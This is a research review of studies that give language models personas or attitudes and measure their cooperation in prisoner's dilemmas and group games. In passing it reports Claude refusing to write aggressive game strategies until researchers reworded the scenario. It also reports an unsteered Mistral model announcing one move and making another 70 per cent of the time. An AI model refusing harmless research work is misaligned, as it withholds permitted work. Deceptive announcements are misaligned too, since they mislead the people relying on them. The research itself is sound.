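Researchers have been assigning characters to models and testing how they respond to different partners since the early versions of ChatGPT. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote three role prompts for each of four dispositions. An altruistic agent might be a "compassionate social worker", and a competitive one a "ruthless equities trader". A control group got a blank prompt or a generic one, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

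They also randomly varied details that should not matter, such as capitalization, the names of the two options and their order. Their averages therefore depend less on exact wording than averages from single-prompt studies. But every agent, including those in the control group, read that the object was "to earn as much money as possible", so the control group had a goal too.

Each game lasted six rounds. The partner always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat with either a cooperative or an uncooperative first move. The table gives average cooperation across all versions and partners. The last three columns, calculated from the published estimates, show how many times higher the odds of cooperating were with a constant cooperator than with a constant defector. A value of 1 means the agents were equally likely to cooperate with both.

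| Role | Cooperation (%) | March | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Cooperative | 62 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Control | 56 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Selfish | 41 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 34 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The average cooperation rates were in roughly the expected order, but the responses to partners matched the predictions less well. As Phelps and Russell expected, cooperative agents reciprocated in all three versions. Phelps and Russell also expected altruistic agents to cooperate with everyone, but the March and June versions cooperated much less with defectors. Only the November version cooperated about 75 per cent of the time or more with every partner. They expected selfish agents to cooperate as little as possible with everyone, but the two older versions cooperated more with partners who cooperated. Competitive agents' cooperation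 mostly didn't depend on what their partners did, as predicted, but they cooperated more often than expected.

Even the cooperative agents did not play the tit-for-tat strategy that Phelps and Russell had predicted. They cooperated about equally with the constant defector and with the tit-for-tat partner who opened by defecting. Over six rounds, a tit-for-tat player would cooperate once with the constant defector and three times with the other partner. Forgiver would cooperate three times with each, which fits the finding better. Phelps and Russell also note that these agents were more forgiving of constant defectors than expected.

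The three versions differed much less in a game played only once, in which the agent decided how much money to give a partner. On average, altruistic agents gave 44 per cent, cooperative agents 38, selfish agents 5 and competitive agents 3, and the pattern was similar in every version. A role can therefore make versions about equally generous without making them respond to a partner's behaviour in the same way.

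In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) gave Llama 2 13B seven personality descriptions of about ten words each, ranging from selfish to cooperative. For each description, they asked the model for its next move after each of the 16 possible two-round histories, and repeated this 50 times. The most selfish description produced about 10 per cent cooperation and the most cooperative about 70 per cent, both with fairly consistent answers. Descriptions that mixed selfish and cooperative motives produced intermediate rates and much less consistent answers.

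Suzuki and Arita then let the personality descriptions evolve. Agents with higher scores had more descendants, and the model occasionally reworded a description to make it more cooperative or more selfish. Over 15 runs of 1,000 generations, cooperation averaged 31 per cent, and the populations were mostly uncooperative with occasional cooperative periods. In the run they describe in detail, a population dominated by the description "Thrives in teamwork, prioritizing shared growth and success" collapsed after a more selfish personality invaded it.

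### Steering activations instead of prompting

Researchers can also change a model's personality without describing it in the prompt, by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) did this with Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model, Mistral Nemo, in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*.

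To find a direction for agreeableness, Ong and colleagues made two versions of each of a set of neutral, unfinished texts. One began with a statement that the model's personality was 100 per cent agreeable, and the other with a statement that it was 0 per cent agreeable. They recorded the model's activations in each layer for both versions and subtracted one from the other. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, to get one direction per layer. During the game, they multiplied these directions by 3.5 and added them to the activations in a block of middle layers each time the model produced a piece of text.

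The table gives median results from ten-round games, as percentages.

| Measure | Partner | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability: cooperating with a defector | Always defects | 0 | 44 |
| Forgiveness: cooperating once the partner has returned to cooperation | Random | 0 | 75 |
| Retaliation: defecting after the partner defected | Random | 100 | 25 |

Forgiveness, defined as cooperating straight after a defection, is the reverse of the retaliation score, so it rose from 0 to 75 per cent. The steered model cooperated after most of the random partner's defections but in fewer than half of its rounds with the constant defector. It seems to have kept some ability to distinguish a partner that sometimes defects from one that always does.

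Steering also affected honesty. In a version of the game with messages, the unsteered model announced one move but made another 70 per cent of the time. After steering towards agreeableness, it did so 10 per cent of the time or less.

These results show the same trend as those of Sakai and colleagues, with agreeableness making models from both OpenAI and Mistral more cooperative and easier to exploit. But steering is not fully independent of prompting, because Ong and colleagues derived the steering direction from the model's reaction to a persona prompt. They also chose the factor of 3.5 to make the effect as large as possible. Another model would need its own steering direction, and the same factor might be too weak or too strong for it.

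Ong and colleagues compared unsteered models from three labs. The median cooperation rate was 70 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 10 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, with Mistral Nemo in between. They steered only Mistral Nemo, so they could not show whether steering all three models towards agreeableness would close this gap.

### Sixteen types in three labs' models

*NetworkGames* compares models from different labs under the same personalities. Each agent received a short description of one of sixteen personality types and played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of the same model assigned each of the types. Whether a type was Thinking or Feeling mattered most. Thinking types favour logic and objective criteria, while Feeling types give more weight to people's feelings and values. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

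| Model | Feeling | Thinking | Difference | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 76.4 | 21.7 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 57.8 | 2.1 | 55.7 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | – | – | – | 27.8 |

According to an appendix, the types are polarised in Gemma, relatively uniform in Qwen and in between in Llama. The appendix reports a significant difference in the same direction for Qwen but gives no separate rates.

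The difference in cooperation between Feeling and Thinking types was almost the same in Gemma and Llama when measured in percentage points, but much larger in Gemma when measured in odds, because its Thinking types almost never cooperated. The odds of cooperating were about 64 times higher for Feeling types than for Thinking types in Gemma, and about 12 times higher in Llama. Even with the same personality type, Llama cooperated more than Gemma, by 19 percentage points under Feeling and 20 under Thinking.

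*NetworkGames* reports a neutral condition only for Llama. With no information about its own or its partner's personality, Llama cooperated 7.4 per cent of the time, less than under either kind of personality, so even a "rational" persona made it more cooperative. GPT-3.5 cooperated more than half the time in the control group, and selfish and competitive roles lowered its cooperation. Whether a persona raises or lowers cooperation can depend on how much the model cooperates without one.

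Some of the Feeling descriptions are close to instructions. Three of the eight say the agent values "harmony and cooperation". But even when the prompt gave only the name of the type, many pairs of Feeling types cooperated in every round, and the agents differed slightly more than with the full descriptions. The model evidently already had associations with the type names.

Removing the record of earlier moves left Llama's average cooperation rate almost unchanged, at 49.3 per cent. This suggests that the agents followed their assigned type more than their partner's behaviour, although similar averages could hide changes in who cooperated with whom. If the agents mostly ignored earlier moves, they were not playing strategies such as tit-for-tat or Forgiver.

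In *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025), agents with a Thinking personality defected in roughly 90 per cent of rounds and those with a Feeling personality in about 50 per cent. The Feeling agents also changed their move more often, 16 per cent of the time compared with 7, which the paper interprets as greater responsiveness. But an agent that defects in nine rounds out of ten has few opportunities to switch, so the difference may follow from the defection rates.

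### Twenty characters in Split or Steal

Character sketches contain more detail than trait scores or types, but they hardly changed how some models behaved. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 fictional Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a short life story. One is a psychology student who believes the best of people, and another is a car salesman who is always thinking of his own financial gain. The models were Ministral 3 3B from Mistral, phi4 14B from Microsoft, and Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B from Google.

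Each character played 15 rounds with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini, which had a fixed prompt and no assigned personality. In every round, the two exchanged remarks in European Portuguese and then chose Split or Steal at the same time. The payoffs were the same as in Axelrod's tournaments, so Split is cooperation and Steal is defection. Each model played every character once at each of two temperature settings, which control how random its output is, for a total of 160 games.

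Both players chose Split in about 74 per cent of the rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. The models' own cooperation rate across all characters was therefore between 74 and 85 per cent. Ministral and phi4 chose Split in every round of most of their games, at both temperatures. The two Gemma models varied more, and some of their games resembled tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger.

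The strategy names are only approximate. For example, an agent counted as grim trigger if it opened with Split and, after one of its partner's steals, chose Steal in every remaining round. An agent could meet this test even if it had forgiven several earlier steals or had stolen before its partner did.

Leon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the characters into five groups by their dominant Big Five trait. Games with characters high in agreeableness or conscientiousness were among the most cooperative. Self-interested characters and those high in openness exploited their partners most. The result for openness seems to conflict with Sakai and colleagues' finding that openness hardly matters, but the high-openness group had only two characters. One is emotionally detached and the other loves risk, and these qualities could explain their stealing better than openness does.

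Leon and colleagues did not calculate how much of the variation came from the characters and how much from the models. The model seems to have mattered more, since two of the four models mostly cooperated in every round, which left little for a character to change. Leon and colleagues say that this limits how well they can separate the persona's effect from the model's default behaviour.

The partner usually cooperated, which may also have hidden some differences because the models had few defections to respond to. Ministral often revealed its decision at the end of its remarks, so the partner could react before choosing. Leon and colleagues recommend using partners with fixed strategies and repeating the experiment in English.

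### What one lab's models can show about the others

Experiments on a single lab's models can only disprove the claim that a persona makes all models play alike. If two OpenAI models with the same agreeableness score treat defectors differently, that score does not make all labs' models play alike. Altruistic roles do not either, because the three versions of GPT-3.5 did not all play alike when given them.

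Agreement within one lab is harder to interpret because its models may share training data and methods. The four large Claude models Affonso tested cooperated at nearly the same rate without any persona. A researcher who gave a persona only to these models and found similar rates could easily credit the persona for a similarity that was already there. The Google models Affonso tested differed far more, so they would be a much harder test of the same persona.

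The experiments that do include several labs' models, *NetworkGames* and Leon and colleagues' study, are limited by their use of small open models, which may respond to personalities differently from the large models that the same companies sell. *NetworkGames* also paired each model only with itself, so Gemma's agents faced less cooperative partners than Llama's did.

None of these studies gave the same trait scores to large models from several labs and had them play the same fixed opponents. The design used by Sakai and colleagues could do this with little change. Setting agreeableness to 5 would be more informative than setting it to 1, which may reduce every model's cooperation to zero. The games against the constant defector and the random player would be the most useful, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in those games.

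## Models that write a whole strategy under an assigned attitude

A model with an assigned attitude describes its whole strategy in words before the game, and a program based on the description plays every round. In the two-player game, the cooperative strategies from four recent models nearly always cooperated with each other. The models' aggressive strategies cooperated with these cooperative ones between 3 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In a group game, cooperation rates differed more among the models' cooperative strategies than among their selfish ones. Much of this reversal comes from differences in how the two studies average their results.

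### From a description to a program

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for the prisoner's dilemma because language models had been poor at reading a record of moves. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in rock-paper-scissors against opponents that followed simple patterns, such as copying the model's last move. GPT-3 did about as well as random guessing even when the opponent never changed its move. GPT-4 picked up some patterns, but the models missed many others.

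A program reads the history without error and runs without further requests to the model, however long the game lasts. People can also inspect it before using it. The original worry about reading errors matters less for recent models, most of which responded clearly to their partner's last move in Affonso's games.

Coding can also affect how a strategy plays, because a program may not match its description. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o code every strategy, including Claude's, and repaired bugs by hand when the intention was clear.

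Another is recall of textbook strategies. In one version of the prompt, Willis and colleagues disguised the game as a real situation, such as a negotiation over trade, and the models still answered with strategies from game theory. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, note that tit-for-tat appears often in training data. They had one model, Kimi-K2, write and rewrite programs under a cooperative, a deceptive or a purely payoff-maximising goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler with each rewrite and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. If two labs' models write similar programs, the reason may be that both learned from the same literature.

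### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Willis and colleagues asked each model for 25 strategies for each of three attitudes. Each model's 75 strategies then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. The cooperative and neutral strategies were hard to tell apart, and they cooperated with each other in almost every round. Either the models did not distinguish the two attitudes in this game, or they tend to cooperate even when told to be neutral.

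The aggressive strategies differed more. Against cooperative strategies, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated 26 per cent of the time and Claude's 15 per cent. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned about 3 points each a round. When GPT-4o's aggressive strategies played cooperative ones, they earned 2.09 points a round and their opponents earned 1.55. Claude's earned 1.42 and their opponents 1.41, so they lowered both scores and gained no advantage.

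Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the disguised story was about academic researchers hiding findings from a colleague. Willis and colleagues moved the story to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped being a problem.

### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), who also wrote *Not a Monolith*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for the plain prompt. Each column heading lists the strategy making the choice, followed by its opponent. Both strategies come from the same model.

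| Model | Aggressive v. aggressive | Aggressive v. cooperative | Cooperative v. aggressive | Neutral v. cooperative | Cooperative v. cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| *Range* | 41.3 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
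| *Standard deviation* | 19.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The four models clearly behaved differently under the "aggressive" persona. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for much of the spread, but the other three still differ by 27 points against cooperative opponents. Against those opponents, the persona effect (the cooperative persona's result minus the aggressive persona's) ranges from 37 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 97.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

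Against aggressive opponents, the cooperative strategies cooperated about as often as those opponents did, with rates within 0.1 points of each other in every model. The payoffs suggest that the cooperative strategies retaliated when the other side defected. The aggressive strategies earned only 0.003 to 0.005 points a round more than their cooperative opponents. One unanswered defection puts a player 5 points ahead, or 0.005 points a round over 1,000 rounds. An aggressive strategy therefore gained, on average, no more than one unanswered defection per match, which is also the most that any strategy can gain against tit-for-tat. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies had allowed about 108 unanswered defections per match.

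Under the cooperative attitude, the four models seem to have written similar rules, close to tit-for-tat, as well as cooperating at similar rates. This is stronger evidence of convergence than cooperation rates near 100 per cent alone. But these are averages over 25 strategies, and shared training data could explain the agreement.

A model's written strategies may also differ from its play. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated with each other 88 per cent of the time, whereas the small GPT-5 models rarely cooperated when they chose move by move in Affonso's games. These are different model versions, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference.

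### The Moran process

Both studies also tested which attitude would spread if successful players were copied. They used a Moran process, a model from population genetics, with these steps:

1. Start with 12 players. A balanced population has four of each attitude, and a biased one has eight aggressive players and two each of the others.
2. Each player plays every other player, using a strategy drawn at random from its attitude's 25 for each match, and adds up its points.
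3. Pick one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its points, and replace a randomly chosen player with the copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that dies out cannot return, so every run ends with a single winning attitude. If all attitudes earned the same, each would win in proportion to its starting share, so aggressive players would win 33 per cent of runs with balanced populations and 67 per cent of runs with biased ones.

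GPT-4o's results depended on the starting mix of attitudes. Its published payoffs imply that in the balanced population, an aggressive player earns about 22.8 points a round, summed over its eleven opponents, while a cooperative or neutral player earns about 27.1. Aggression won 14 per cent of those runs. In the biased population, cooperative and neutral players meet so many aggressive ones that all three attitudes earn 21.4 points, and aggression won 66 per cent of the runs, almost exactly its starting share.

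The table gives the percentage of runs that aggression won with the plain prompt. Willis and colleagues ran each process 100 times, and Zúñiga Bolívar ran each 500 times. In the noisy games, each player's move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped.

| Model | Balanced | Balanced, noisy | Biased | Biased, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
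| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| *Equal payoffs* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, aggressive strategies never did better than their starting share. Zúñiga Bolívar instead emphasises that cooperation was the most common winner in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. That count is less informative than the result for aggression, because cooperative and neutral strategies are often so similar that the winner is a matter of chance. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's populations ended up cooperative in 49 per cent of runs and neutral in another 49 per cent.

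Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that a model's provider correlates most strongly with the outcome, and cites Payne and Alloui-Cros's descriptions of Gemini and OpenAI's models as support. The results under the plain prompt don't support this conclusion. In balanced populations without noise, models from three labs all had a 2 per cent rate of aggressive takeover, and the only significant differences were between Gemini 3.1 Pro and each of the other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

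The largest gap that Zúñiga Bolívar tests, 65 against 12 per cent in biased populations, is between Gemini 2.5 Flash under the disguised prompt and Claude under the plain one. When both had the disguised prompt, the rates were 65 and 32 per cent. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that coding ability could account for part of any difference, because each lab's model coded its own strategies.

### Self-critique

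In another version of the prompt, the model lists criticisms of its own strategy and then rewrites it. The next table compares this version with the plain prompt. The persona effect is an average over opponents of all three attitudes. The payoff ratio is the aggressive strategies' average payoff divided by the cooperative strategies', so 1 means both do equally well. "Takeovers" is the percentage of balanced, noiseless populations that became aggressive.

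| Model | Persona effect, plain | With critique | Payoff ratio, plain | With critique | Takeovers, plain | With critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 16 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 2 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 52 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 2 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 17 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 63 | 47 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 2 | 4 |

Self-critique weakened the assigned attitude in every model, by 40 points in Claude but only 9 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A persona's effect can therefore depend heavily on whether the model gets to revise its first answer.

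Willis et al. and Zúñiga Bolívar both warn that self-critique could be dangerous because it makes aggressive strategies more competitive, though Claude's did better largely by becoming less aggressive. With the plain prompt, two of Claude's aggressive strategies defected constantly against each other and earned 1.00 point each per round. After self-critique, they earned 2.43 each. A population of these revised strategies is more likely to take over but far less harmful when it does. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies still earned only 1.07 against each other after self-critique, so the critique did little to make them less aggressive.

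### Ten per cent noise

When each player's move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, at least one move flips in 19 per cent of rounds. Two tit-for-tat players score much worse as a result, because each copies the other's mistakes. Over a long match the four possible outcomes become equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. Two players who always try to cooperate would each average 2.89.

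Pairs of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 2.62, between these two figures, so they forgave some apparent defections. Pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's earned only 2.07, less than plain tit-for-tat would have. With the disguised prompt, Claude's pairs earned 2.51. Willis and colleagues suggest that a real-world setting helped Claude allow for accidents.

Noise also brought the attitudes closer to equal success. On average across Zúñiga Bolívar's twelve combinations of model and prompt, it raised the share of aggressive takeovers from 13 to 29 per cent in balanced populations and from 42 to 64.5 per cent in biased ones. With noise, both shares were just below what equal payoffs would produce, so noise mainly removed aggression's disadvantage rather than giving it an advantage.

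The same point applies to a comparison between models. Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to noise by the fall in cooperative takeovers, which averaged 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Most of GPT's fall comes from the self-critique prompt, where noise reduced the share of runs won by cooperation from 70 to 42 per cent. Claude's share under the same prompt went from 39 to 41 per cent. GPT's share fell further because it started higher, and with noise it was still about level with Claude's.

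### Three group games

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, extended the method to groups. Models can also play such games live, choosing each contribution in turn, but here only their programs play. In all three games, each player either cooperates or defects in every round:

- In the public goods game, a player keeps 1 point or contributes it. The group's contributions are doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only half a point of its own contribution, so defecting always pays more, although everyone earns 2 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
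- In the collective risk game, contributing also costs 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes. The group does best when exactly half do.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If all cooperate, half the stock remains and grows back completely. If all defect, nothing remains for later rounds.

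Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. The prompt named the attitude with one of eight words, four for a collective attitude ("altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" and "prosocial") and four for a selfish one ("individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" and "selfish").

Willis and colleagues then compared how the programs respond to every possible history in a seven-round game with four players. A program is told only how many of its three opponents cooperated in each round, so each round has four possible results. There is 1 possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461. The cooperation rates across these histories describe a program's behaviour in far more situations than would arise in ordinary play.

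Willis and colleagues measure how far apart two attitudes are by dividing the distance between their average lists by the typical variation within an attitude. They also report this distance for each of the eight words, measured from the strategies written under the opposite attitude. The table averages those eight figures.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
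| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Gemini's cooperation levels varied least between attitudes, in every game and for every attitude word. Its selfish strategies cooperated more than the other models' selfish strategies, and its collective strategies cooperated less than their collective ones. Gemini's selfish strategies were also much more likely to cooperate in the first round, and its collective strategies were the only ones that tended strongly to defect in the last round of the public goods and common pool games.

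The choice of word also affected the strategies. In the common pool game, all three models wrote strategies under the word "collective" that were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under the other three words for the collective attitude. Using only that word would have made the collective attitude look much weaker.

### Why the spread reverses

In the public goods game, the three models' average cooperation rates ranged from 8 to 14 per cent for selfish strategies, a spread of 6 points, and from 39 to 68 per cent for collective strategies, a spread of 29 points. In the two-player game against cooperative opponents, the spread between models was 60 points under the aggressive attitude and less than 1 point under the cooperative one.

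The collective strategies no longer cooperate nearly 100 per cent of the time because most of the 5,461 histories contain many defections, whereas two cooperative players in the two-player game almost never see one. For example, the published program closest to GPT-5.4 Mini's average collective behaviour starts by cooperating and continues as long as at least half the group, including itself, cooperated in the last round. Four copies of this program would cooperate for the whole game. Across all possible histories, however, this condition is met three times in four if the program cooperated in the last round and half the time if it defected. Its long-run cooperation rate *x* therefore satisfies *x* = 0.75*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*), which gives two thirds.

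The two-player results fit this explanation. When the opponents were aggressive, the cooperative strategies' rates ranged from 3 to 63 per cent. Cooperative and collective strategies behave differently across models only when they have defections to respond to. In the two-player game, they differed because their opponents differed. In the group game, every program faces the same histories, so the 29-point range comes from differences between the programs.

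The selfish strategies' cooperation rates are close together partly because of the last round. Three quarters of the histories lead into round 7, where these strategies almost always defect. If every history counts equally, a program that always defects in that round can't have a cooperation rate above 25 per cent, even if it cooperates in every earlier round.

Averaging over all histories can hide large differences. With a multiplier of 2, the published program closest to Claude's average selfish behaviour would cooperate in 19 per cent of cases in rounds 3 to 6, and the one closest to Gemini's in 51 per cent. Over all histories, their rates are about 5 and 14 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 32 points to 9. In the two-player matches, by contrast, the last round is only one of a thousand.

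The floor is only part of the explanation. The collective strategies also differ more when cooperation is measured in odds. The odds of cooperating are more than three times as high at 68 per cent as at 39 per cent, but about twice as high at 14 per cent as at 8 per cent. The choice of models also contributes, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced the most cooperative aggressive strategies in the two-player game, was not in the group games.

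### Mixed groups and imitation

Willis and colleagues also mixed collective and selfish programs from the same model to see how well the whole group did. Gemini's groups were the most robust to selfish members, especially in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues link this to the tendency of Gemini's selfish strategies to open with cooperation. In groups of 64 playing the collective risk game, no model's groups reached the threshold when most members were selfish.

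An earlier version of the paper tested different models and used the word "exploitative" for the selfish attitude. Groups of exploitative programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 defected throughout the public goods game, whereas groups of programs by DeepSeek R1 did well. In the collective risk game, some of GPT-5 Mini's programs assumed a rota for contributing, although the prompt said players could not rely on one. They then defected to punish players who had not followed it.

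To model users switching to more successful agents, Willis and colleagues let agents copy one another's model and attitude. This puts different labs' strategies in competition, unlike the Moran process. A larger payoff gap makes copying more likely, and a parameter β sets how much more. A common formula gives the probability of copying as 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other agent earned. With a gap of half a point, the probability is 62 per cent when β is 1 and 88 per cent when β is 4.

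The table shows outcomes for β = 1 and 16 games per agent in each generation. Willis and colleagues found little difference with four games. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that the worst possible total is 0% and the best is 100%.

| Game | Group size | Collective share (%) | Most common agents | Welfare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40 | Claude selfish and Gemini selfish, 26% each | 63 |
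| Collective risk | 4 | 19 | Claude selfish, 37% | 57 |
| Common pool | 4 | 54 | Gemini collective and Gemini selfish, 42% each | 90 |
| Public goods | 64 | 10 | GPT selfish, 66% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9 | GPT selfish, 79% | 23 |
| Common pool | 64 | 20 | Claude selfish, 36% | 14 |

Selfish agents did much better here than aggressive ones did in the Moran process. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict but does not resolve it. A likely reason is that a player in a two-player game can retaliate against the one opponent who defected, while defecting in return in a group also hurts the members who cooperated. In a public goods group of 64, a contributor also gets back only about 0.03 points for each point it gives.

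Selfish strategies from different labs' models can fare very differently under imitation, even when their cooperation rates are only a few points apart. In the public goods game with groups of 64, GPT's selfish agents made up 66 per cent of the population, Gemini's 17 per cent and Claude's 6 per cent. In groups of four, GPT's made up only 8 per cent, so which model's selfish strategies succeed depends on the size of the group.

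## Group games with assigned goals and a named partner

In a three-player game with a shared pot, models from three labs played much alike when told to be selfish, but when told to be cooperative they differed in how much and for how long they contributed. Telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself also changes its play, but the direction of the change depends on the model, the goal and the wording of the prompt.

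In the main experiment on named partners, Long and Teplica (2025, *The AI in the Mirror*) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B.

### One round of the game

Each game lasted 20 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and put between 0 and 10 of them into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. For example, if one player contributes 8 points and the other 2, the pool of 10 grows to 16 and each player gets 8 back. The first player ends the round with 2 + 8 = 10 points and the second with 8 + 8 = 16.

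Each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 points while the pair gains 0.6. A player earns the most in a single round by contributing nothing, whatever the partner does. But players get 16 points each if both contribute everything, and 10 each if both contribute nothing. If players could only contribute everything or nothing, this would be a prisoner's dilemma with a weak temptation to defect. Defecting against a cooperator would earn a player 2 points more than cooperating, while mutual cooperation would earn each player 6 points more than mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, both differences are 2.

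Each model's prompt contained either the rules alone (neutral) or the rules plus "Prioritize collective welfare" or "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff". Long and Teplica ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of these prompts. In one version, the prompt described the partner as another AI agent. In the other, it gave the model's own name as the partner's, so GPT-4o read that it was playing GPT-4o when its partner was Claude.

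### What the name changed

Long and Teplica plot the contributions round by round. The table below gives their figures for the effect of the name, measured as the change in a model's average contribution per round, in points. In each row, the first goal was assigned to GPT-4o or Llama, and the second to Claude or Qwen.

| Goals | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
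| Collective, collective | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Collective, neutral | −2.0 | −1.6 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Collective, selfish | −2.0 | +3.9 | +2.6 | +4.2 |
| Neutral, collective | +0.1 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Neutral, neutral | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Neutral, selfish | +2.1 | +3.0 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| Selfish, collective | +1.2 | +0.3 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Selfish, neutral | +2.2 | +2.3 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
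| Selfish, selfish | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

The paper's text reports that all four models contributed less when both had the selfish goal and the prompt named them. The last row of the table shows all four contributing more, and a later passage in the text matches the table.

When told they were facing themselves, GPT-4o and Qwen contributed less with the collective goal and more with the selfish one. Claude's contributions rose by 3.4 points on average with the selfish goal but hardly changed with the collective one. Long and Teplica suspect that a model told it is facing itself expects a partner of equal ability, and that models with a collective goal may then become wary of defection. The models rarely mentioned this in their written reasoning.

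Llama seems to be an exception, because its contributions moved in the same direction as Qwen's in all nine pairings instead of following its own goal. Llama was also the only model without a gap of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before either player had seen a move. It was probably reacting to Qwen's contributions and not to the name.

A missing sentence in the prompt may explain the large increases in contributions under the selfish goal. In the paper's main text, the selfish prompt that names the partner includes a sentence about maximising self-payoff, but the appendix omits it. If the models received the prompt as printed in the appendix, the comparison was between a selfish prompt and a nearly neutral one, and we would expect higher contributions under the nearly neutral one. The omission may also be only a copying error in the appendix. It cannot explain the decreases under the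 collective goal, where both versions of the prompt stated the goal.

### Reworded prompts

Long and Teplica repeated the experiment partly in response to Claude's reasoning. The original prompt had restated the rules and the partner's name every round, and in one game Claude's reasoning included a complaint about "the SEVENTH reminder". For the second experiment, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the name, and no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution. The table compares the effect of the name in the two experiments, averaged over the partner's three possible goals.

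| Model | Collective, first | Reworded | Neutral, first | Reworded | Selfish, first | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +2.1 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.1 |

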